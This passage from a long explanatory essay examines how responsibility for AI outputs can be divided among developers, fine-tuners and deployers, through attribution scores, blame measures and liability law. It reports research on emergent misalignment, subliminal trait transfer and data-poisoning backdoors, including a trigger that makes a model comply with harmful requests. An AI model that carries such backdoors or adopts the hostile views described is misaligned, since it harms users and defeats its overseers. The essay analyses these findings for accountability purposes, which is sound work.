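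3. **Behaviour.** Multiplying the difference that remains at the end of training by the gradient of γ gives the update's estimated effect on behaviour.
4. **The stage.** Adding up the effects of all the updates in the stage gives its AA-Score.

The results of the second step don't depend on the behaviour in question, so a developer can calculate them once and reuse them for any output.

Like an influence function, the method approximates curved changes with straight lines. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error. The limit grows with the square of the size of the skipped updates, and exponentially with the learning rate, the instability of training and the number of steps since the stage began. Pretraining is therefore the hardest stage to score reliably.

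### How accurate are the scores?

The simplest experiments used handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 100 images containing only one 4, which they inserted at step 30. That step had the highest score for recognising 4s and a slightly negative one for recognising 9s, which look similar. In another run they gave 500 of 10,000 images the wrong labels, and the steps that used those images had negative scores. When they retrained the networks without the stages they had scored, the true effects on different test images had an average correlation of about 0.95 with the estimates.

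They also trained three larger models in three stages each, and compared the scores with retraining:

| Task and model | What each stage used | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting blonde hair in photos (ResNet-18) | A different 1,000 photos | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Spotting toxic comments (Gemma 3) | Comments about a religious, a racial and a gender identity | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
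| Spotting enlarged hearts in X-rays (DenseNet-121) | Patients in the US, Spain and Vietnam | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In eight of the nine cases, AA-Score did better than DVEmb, a data attribution method that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to stages. The prediction that early stages are harder to score fits the photo results but not the X-ray results, where the last stage had the lowest correlation.

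In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of an unwanted shortcut. Hair colour and gender are correlated in the photo collection, so a model can learn to use gender to predict hair colour. They divided a training run into ten stages and scored each by how much it had taught the model about gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the correct gender by 0.113, and retraining without the stage with the most negative score raised it by 0.086. This is good evidence that developers can use the scores to decide where to intervene.

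These results are weaker evidence for dividing money or blame. A correlation shows that estimated and true effects rise and fall together across test examples, but doubling every estimate would not change it. None of the stages was the pretraining of a language model, and the formulas are for SGD with momentum, not AdamW. Keeping the necessary records made the image models take three to six times as long to train, but added only 10 to 20 percent to the time for fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights.

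The method can also miss deliberate sabotage. When Zhang and colleagues put poisoned images in a few batches of training data, those batches stood out clearly, but when they spread the images over every batch, the scores no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones. They recommend using the scores as part of a wider audit, not as definitive evidence of fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices by other people about data, labels and infrastructure.

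### Why stage effects do not divide neatly

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much credit each stage deserves. Suppose a model scores 0 on a chemistry test with neither stage of training, 10 with pretraining alone, 5 with fine-tuning alone and 80 with both. Three reasonable rules give three different answers:

| Rule | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each stage in turn | 80 − 5 = 75 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 145 |
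| Follow the order of training | 10 − 0 = 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 |
| Shapley value | (10 + 75) / 2 = 42.5 | (5 + 70) / 2 = 37.5 | 80 |

The stages produce 15 points separately, and the other 65 appear only when the model has had both. The rules differ only in how they assign those 65 points. Removal credits each stage with all 65, assigning credit in order of training credits them all to fine-tuning, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

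Assigning credit in the order of training follows what actually happened, but it favours the last contributor. The Shapley value avoids this by giving weight to a model that nobody would build, one fine-tuned without pretraining. The removal rule uses the but-for test, which checks whether the output would have occurred without a given contribution. This is often the right test for blame, since two parties can both be fully to blame for the same harm.

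This example also shows a limit of the AA-Score. Because the AA-Score adds up the effects of single updates, the score for both stages together must equal the sum of the scores for each stage. The true effects here are 75, 70 and 80, so the AA-Score cannot get all three right. Zhang and colleagues accept that their approximation may be too simple when such interactions are large.

A stage's effect also depends on what would have replaced it. If the final score is 80 and would have been 78 with a rival's base model, the developer's model raised it by only 2 points. That difference is a sensible basis for what the fine-tuner should have paid for the model, but using it to measure responsibility brings back the excuse that something else would have caused a similar result anyway.

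### From cause to blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure that handles substitutes better. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. An action that is not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

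This gives a reasonable answer for duplicated data. If two hospitals supply the same records and either set would have been enough, each hospital has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. However, the degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. In the close election, the six voters' degrees add up to 6.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

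The degree of blame then depends largely on whose knowledge counts. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if the doctor had no idea of the danger, but high if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern let the person applying the definition choose whose knowledge to use, much as a court has to decide what harm was foreseeable.

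The definition adds knowledge to causation, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. A company that knows its product has a 1 percent chance of killing someone would have a degree of blame of about 0.01, even if a cheap test could have removed the risk. Most people would blame that company much more than one that had already taken every precaution. The number is more useful for showing how blame changes with knowledge than for setting a penalty.

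### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

Several recent findings make it harder to say what a developer or fine-tuner should have known. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* summarizes the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026. It reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

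Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent, respectively, of questions outside those subjects.

The largest comparison suggests that the base model matters as much as the fine-tuning data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They scored the change in each model from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as possible). Average scores across the datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. When they fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with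 harmless answers, the change was close to zero.

Harmful fine-tuning data was therefore necessary, but the same data did great damage to one model and almost none to another. Neither stage alone produced the damage, just as neither alone produces the 65 points in the chemistry example. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

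Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the details are uncertain. Qwen3.8-27B may have done well because LoRA reaches fewer parts of its unusual design, and Ministral-3-14B became less capable, which may explain some of its bad answers. On eight questions from the original study, the models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, although broader tests found other changes, such as more discrimination. The effect is real, but a fine-tuner can't assume that it will appear or that a short test will detect it.

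The discovery that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to give violent advice also affects how much someone is to blame for that advice. Someone who fine-tuned a model this way in 2023 had little reason to expect the result, but someone who does so now without testing the model's behaviour on other subjects has ignored a published warning. They are equally responsible for the result, but the second is more to blame.

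### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student acquired the trait too.

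van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed this and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student learned from 10,000 number sequences, while a control student learned from sequences that an unmodified model had generated. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

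Reading the data would not have helped, since it was only numbers. Even a statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance.

The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that the effect can occur without a shared base, using small Pythia models, which come in versions with different starting weights and data orders. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students picked up the preference more strongly than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and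 the data order differed, only 19 percent did, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model and with a different optimiser. Relying on full fine-tuning as a safeguard would therefore be unwise.

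Accountability is difficult to assign when a fine-tuned model acquires a harmful trait from a party the fine-tuner has never dealt with. Suppose someone gives a copy of A's model such a trait, uses the copy to generate harmless-looking data and publishes the data. If B then fine-tunes A's model on the data, B's model may acquire the trait. The publisher's data, B's choice to use it and the shared base model are all causes. But only the publisher knew about the trait, and B could have inspected every record without finding it. B could still have tested the finished model, which seems fairer to expect of a fine-tuner than detecting the trait in the data.

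### A few hundred poisoned documents

Sabotage raises a different problem, because a tiny part of the data can have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The behaviour in this case was producing gibberish.

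The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made another model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do before release.

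A provider's share of the data is a poor guide to its share of the blame. If blame were divided equally among records, someone who planted a few poisoned documents would receive almost none. Measuring blame by removing one provider's data at a time can also mislead. If two people independently planted 250 documents each with the same trigger and effect, removing either set alone would not change the model's behavior, though each person would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

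The developer is also a cause, since it chose to train on text it had not checked. How much blame it deserves depends on whether it could reasonably have found a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions. The poisoner's intention is a strong reason to put most of the blame on them, but none of these calculations include it.

### What happens after training

Comparing training stages requires holding everything else fixed, including the prompt. In practice, the deployer and the user choose much of the model's input.

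Nief and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, the hidden instruction that comes before a user's message. With that system prompt in place, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about its preferences. With the same weights but no system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, close to the 8.9 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

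A deployer can therefore bring out a trait that it didn't create and doesn't know about. A test without the deployer's system prompt might miss the trait. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it, and the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in certain contexts.

Tools and retrieved documents affect outputs in ways that training records don't show. If a model searches the web before it answers, its output depends on what the search finds that day, so the same request may get different answers a week apart. An error in a chemical database can cause a bad recommendation even if every stage of training went well.

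The counterfactual approach also works for deployment, where it takes much less compute than for training. An investigator can run the same model many times with and without a system prompt or document and compare the answers. This requires a record of the exact model version, instructions, search results and sampling settings. The comparison becomes harder when the model takes many steps by itself, because removing one document may change every later search, just as skipping one training update changes all the later ones.

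The user's choices are even harder to measure. B's fine-tuned models proposed the compound about 12 times in 1,000 attempts. If E had asked once, the compound probably would not have appeared. By asking 1,000 times, E could be almost certain of seeing it, but still had to pick it out from hundreds of others. Each training stage has the same effect on the compound's probability per attempt however many times E asks, so a stage score doesn't measure how much E's persistence and judgment mattered.

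### The compound example

In the case of the discovery, A's base model never proposed the compound, while B's fine-tuned models proposed it 12 times in 1,000. An untrained network fine-tuned on the same records would presumably never propose it either. If so, measuring each party's effect by removing its contribution gives A and B 12 each, measuring it in order of training gives A nothing and B all 12, and the Shapley value gives them 6 each. Anyone can measure B's effect without an AA-Score by testing the base model, which A released.

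B could also fine-tune a rival's base model on the same records. If that model proposed the compound 11 times in 1,000, A's model would have made little difference compared with the rival's. A would still have a degree of responsibility of about 1/2, because the discovery would have depended on A if the rival's model had been unavailable.

For the injuries, suppose that the important failure was the lack of a warning. D's system prompt told the model to keep its answers short. Investigators give each version of the model the compound's structure, ask how to develop it into a drug, and count how often the answer mentions possible toxicity:

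| Model | Without D's prompt | With D's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 60% | 50% |
| B's fine-tuned model | 40% | 5% |

B's fine-tuning and D's prompt together reduced the warnings by 55 points. Dividing this reduction by the order of events assigns 20 points to B and 35 to D. The Shapley value assigns 32.5 to B and 22.5 to D, so B would naturally prefer the first method and D the second. A's base model also failed to give a warning 40 percent of the time, but it gave warnings far more often than the product E used.

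The parties may differ more clearly in what they knew. B knew that C's records contained no toxicity results and could have read the research on the side effects of narrow fine-tuning, so it had good reason to check whether the model still warned people about toxic compounds. A could foresee that someone would fine-tune its model for chemistry, but not which data they would use or leave out. A's blame depends more on whether it told fine-tuners about known weaknesses and how to test for them.

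D's degree of blame depends heavily on whether it is judged by what it believed or by what it should have known. Suppose D thought there was a 2 percent chance that its prompt would suppress a warning that would have prevented the injuries. Judged by that belief, its degree of blame is 0.02. But an afternoon of testing on known toxic compounds would have shown D that the prompt removed most of the warnings. If D would then have put the chance at 50 percent, its degree of blame under the second standard is 0.5.

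To test D's part in this, investigators need to know what its system prompt contained on the day E used the product. If D has since changed the prompt and kept no copy, investigators can't fill in the right-hand column of the table, and D's contribution will look like B's.

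## How the law divides responsibility for harm

A court hearing the injured patients' case must decide which firms are liable and in what proportions, even if D has deleted its old system prompt. It must also decide who bears the shortfall if one of those firms can't pay. Measures of influence can't help with that decision, which may matter more to the patients than the exact percentages.

### Fault shares and an insolvent defendant

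In most of the United States, a jury or judge assigns each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility, and the percentages add up to 100. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, bases these percentages on how each party behaved, including what it knew about the risk, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. Measuring how each training stage affected the output provides evidence about that connection, but not about how the parties behaved. No formula combines the two factors, so different juries could reasonably choose different percentages.

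Suppose the patients' losses come to $1,000,000. The court puts 20 percent of the fault on A, the developer, 50 percent on B, the fine-tuner, and 30 percent on D, the deployer. It finds no fault in C or E. B is insolvent and can't pay anything.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. A pays $200,000 and D pays $300,000, so the patients recover $500,000 and lose the half that B owes.

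Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the full $1,000,000 from any liable party, but no more than that in total. A party that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim. If A pays the whole million, it can recover $300,000 from D but nothing from B, so A ends up paying $700,000 even though it was only 20 percent at fault. If the patients collect from D instead, D ends up paying $800,000.

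Reallocation stops the outcome from depending on whom the patients pursue. The court splits B's unpaid $500,000 between A and D in the ratio of their shares, 20 to 30, so A owes another $200,000 and D another $300,000.

| Rule | A pays | D pays | Patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several, patients collect from A, no reallocation | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
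| Joint and several, patients collect from D, no reallocation | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, with reallocation | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

The best argument for joint and several liability is that A and D had some say in whether to deal with B, while the patients had none. This argument is weaker against A if it released its model for anyone to download, since it may never have heard of B. The usual objection is that a defendant with 5 percent of the fault can have to pay all the damages, so lawyers look for a rich defendant with a small share of the fault. In AI cases, that defendant will often be the developer of the base model.

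Many US states compromise. California has joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only several liability for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patients' losses were economic, A and D would together owe $800,000, which is all of the economic losses plus half of the remaining $400,000. California courts don't apply this limit to strict liability claims against firms in the supply chain of a single defective product. Whether a model counts as a product can therefore change how much the victims get.

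### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's own machine or in the cloud. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An older model can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the modification counts as a new arrival on the market. DataGuidance notes that this includes modifications made by a software update or by an AI system's continuous learning.

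A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The main target is the manufacturer, which can also be a company that puts its own name on another company's product. If D sells B's model under D's brand, D is a manufacturer even though it trained nothing.

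Under the directive, A could be liable as the maker of a component if its base model was defective and made B's finished product defective too. A would avoid liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of B's product and not from the base model. It might also avoid liability if it supplied the model as free and open-source software outside commercial activity, because the directive exempts such software. A company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead.

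B's position is more awkward because it modified the model. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, becomes a manufacturer too. Where no other safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it raises the risk or creates a new one, and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. A would probably say that it never foresaw a chemistry model that left out warnings, while B would say that base models are meant to be adapted.

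A modifier can defend itself by proving that the harm came from a part of the product it did not change. This makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old engine. But ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and even if B had used small add-on matrices and left A's weights alone, the model's answers would have depended on both the matrices and the weights.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains. The patients could therefore collect full compensation from A or D if they won against either, even though B is insolvent. National law would govern any contribution claims between the companies.

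### Getting hold of the evidence

Patients can't retrain a model, and they don't have the records an expert would need to do it for them. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant asks and has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. In the compound example, the patients could ask for D's system prompt, the tests B ran after fine-tuning, and whatever A knew about its model's weaknesses in chemistry.

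The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

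Such presumptions would help the patients far more than they would help A and D divide the compensation. Suppose D has lost the prompt, the court presumes a defect, and D pays. To recover any of the money, D must still persuade a court that A or B contributed to the harm, and the missing prompt is a problem for both D and A. A firm therefore has a reason to keep good records even if it never expects a patient to ask for them.

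The patients have a more basic difficulty, which is that the directive doesn't count information as a product. A publisher, for example, isn't liable under it for a mistake in an e-book. D's service is software, but its output was information that a chemist read and acted on, and other people then tested and sold the drug. A court might decide that E's reliance or the drug trials, rather than the software, caused the injuries. Third-party mistakes don't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim if its product was a cause, but someone has to establish that first. In practice the patients would start with the drug's manufacturer, which the example leaves out.

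In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given victims similar access to evidence and, in some circumstances, a presumption that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims must therefore rely on national negligence law to sue a deployer that isn't a manufacturer, such as a hospital using a diagnostic tool. This gives them another reason to sue the maker of the software instead.

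### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act divides duties and not compensation, but the two are connected, since breaking a safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect. Most duties for a high-risk AI system fall on its provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company takes over as provider if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- modifies the system substantially, and it remains high-risk;
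- changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the system was substantially modified or given a new purpose, the original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply information and technical access. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, even if it knows that some customers will ignore that sentence.

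These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments agreed in 2026, postponed compliance to late 2027 or 2028. The EU's AI Office is also still developing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification and how to divide duties along the supply chain.

For general-purpose models like A's, who becomes a provider is a separate question that depends largely on computing power. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate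 the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

By a rough calculation, B falls far short of this threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If A trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, it used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴. One pass over B's 50,000 records, at 500 tokens each, would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

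This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to danger. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with brief fine-tuning runs that would fall far below a third of the original compute. B could remove most of A's safety training and still not become the provider of a new general-purpose model under the presumption. Article 25 wouldn't cover B's chemistry model either, since suggesting compounds to chemists isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. B's liability to the patients would depend on product law and negligence, whatever its status under the AI Act.

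### "The AI did it"

Matthias argued that nobody can justly be blamed for what a learning machine does if nobody controls it. California's *AB 316*, in force since January 2026, bars a version of this argument as a legal defense. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Courts often ask whether harm was foreseeable and whether someone's conduct was blameworthy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), describes the concern that these tests are hard to apply to a machine whose behaviour surprises its makers. The bill doesn't change the tests or how responsibility is divided among A, B and D in the compound example. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that another party was at fault. D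 couldn't blame the model, but it could blame B for the way B trained the model.

### Google as a component maker

A US lawsuit came close to testing whether the supplier of an underlying model can be liable for someone else's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google, which later licensed their technology, rehired key engineers and supplied cloud services, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog.

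Google argued that Garcia had not alleged that the app contained any Google components or that Google had substantially participated in integrating them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed the claim to continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that the judge relied on allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not made any component of the app.

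The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that Google was a component maker. No court will now decide whether it was one in her case, because the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

The ruling is still useful to claimants, but it would not easily apply to a developer like A. Under US law, component makers are usually liable if the component is itself defective, or if they substantially participate in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged a close and continuing relationship between Google and Character.AI, whereas B adapted A's model without A's help. The patients would therefore have to show that the base model itself was defective.

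### The vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is trying to hold a software supplier liable on a different legal basis. He says that screening software from Workday, which sells human-resources tools to employers, unlawfully rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs. US discrimination law imposes duties on employers, but Workday was not his prospective employer. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency because, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

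She reasoned that a program that only applies an employer's own criteria is a tool, whereas Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. This distinction seems sensible, though it may be hard to apply to a general chatbot that an employer has instructed to rank CVs.

It is also legally puzzling how Workday could be an employer's agent, because an agent ordinarily acts under someone else's control and employers may have little idea how Workday's system works. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that "agent" has its ordinary legal meaning in the discrimination statute, and that Lin's 2024 reasoning contains a solution to the problem of control, which Chang calls "Functional Control Inversion." Without such a solution, a vendor could escape liability by making its product too opaque for customers to control.

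The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In 2025 it preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. HR Dive reports that Lin later rejected Workday's argument that the age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from practices that have an unequal effect without any intent to discriminate. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment law go ahead, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). If Mobley's theory succeeds, it adds a defendant with access to the model, but employers won't necessarily escape liability, because a principal can be liable along with its agent.

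### Developer or user?

So far, the main disputes over who is responsible for a particular output have been about copyright. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled largely for GEMA, the German music-rights society, in its case against OpenAI. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics by nine German authors, mostly word for word, in response to simple requests. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that the court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law.

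Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same Munich court reached a similar result in July 2026 against Suno, which makes a music generator. Suno argued that GEMA had written complex prompts designed to produce infringement. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, the judges found the prompts simple and open-ended, and attributed the outputs to "systemic causes", including the training data and the model's architecture. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that this judgment isn't final either. Under the same reasoning, a court could decide differently if a user worked hard to extract a protected song,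 since the prompt would then explain more of the result.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, has since suggested a test that depends more on precautions. His November 2026 opinion concerns a case that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought against Google over news articles that its Gemini chatbot retrieves from the web. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would hold the provider responsible for unlawful uses that are inherent in its business model, or that it has not taken credible and effective measures to counter. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, a provider with good filters could avoid responsibility for an occasional bad output, which seems fairer than holding it responsible for everything a determined user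 can make the chatbot produce.

In London, *Getty Images v. Stability AI* left most of the question unanswered. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* recounts that Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claims about training when it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and also dropped its copyright claims over outputs. Getty argued instead that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an unlawful copy of its photographs. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model's weights did not store the pictures. The Munich judges found that OpenAI's models did contain the lyrics, so the rulings differ partly because of the evidence about each model.

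Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because early versions of Stability's model sometimes put Getty's watermark on generated pictures. Stability tried to blame its users, but the judge held Stability responsible because it controlled the training. The win covers only versions 1 and 2 of the model, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty got permission to appeal on copyright, but Stability was refused permission to appeal on trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

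These judges have been reluctant to let a company blame its users for asking an ordinary question. This helps E somewhat, because E's request for a compound was ordinary. But an output that copies a song can infringe a right as soon as it appears, while a drug can injure patients only after people act on the output. A court in the patients' case would therefore have more reason to examine what E and others did next.

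### When nobody can identify the cause

All this is of little use if nobody knows which model was involved. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours many years later. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother.

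The court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay the percentage of her damages that matched its share of DES sales, unless it could prove it had not made the pills in question. In 1988 the court added that this liability is several, so claimants bear the shares of companies they can't sue or collect from. A company with 10 percent of the market pays a tenth of the damages in every case instead of all the damages in a tenth of the cases. Over many cases, its payments roughly match the harm it caused.

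Market-share liability fits some AI injuries. Suppose many patients are hurt because clinics followed bad dosing advice from one of three chatbots, and the clinics kept no logs. Each injury came from a single chatbot and nobody can identify which, but market shares are easy to find. A company can get out of the case if its logs show that it never gave the advice, which also gives companies a reason to keep records.

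But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while some chatbots are more dangerous than others. Suppose the three companies have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market, and the smallest company's chatbot gives the dangerous advice ten times as often per question as the others. That company would cause about 53 percent of the injuries but pay for only 10 percent of them, so the more careful companies would pay for most of the harm it caused. A court could correct for this by testing all three chatbots on the same questions and weighting the companies' market shares by the results, if the old versions still existed.

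Market-share liability also wouldn't solve the compound example, where A, B and D are all known to have contributed to the same answer, rather than one unidentified model having caused it. It fits training data poorly for the same reason. The percentages in *Sindell* stood for the chance that a company was the cause. If thousands of data providers were charged according to how much text they supplied, their percentages would only measure size, which is a poor guide to effect, as data poisoning shows.

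### What contracts change

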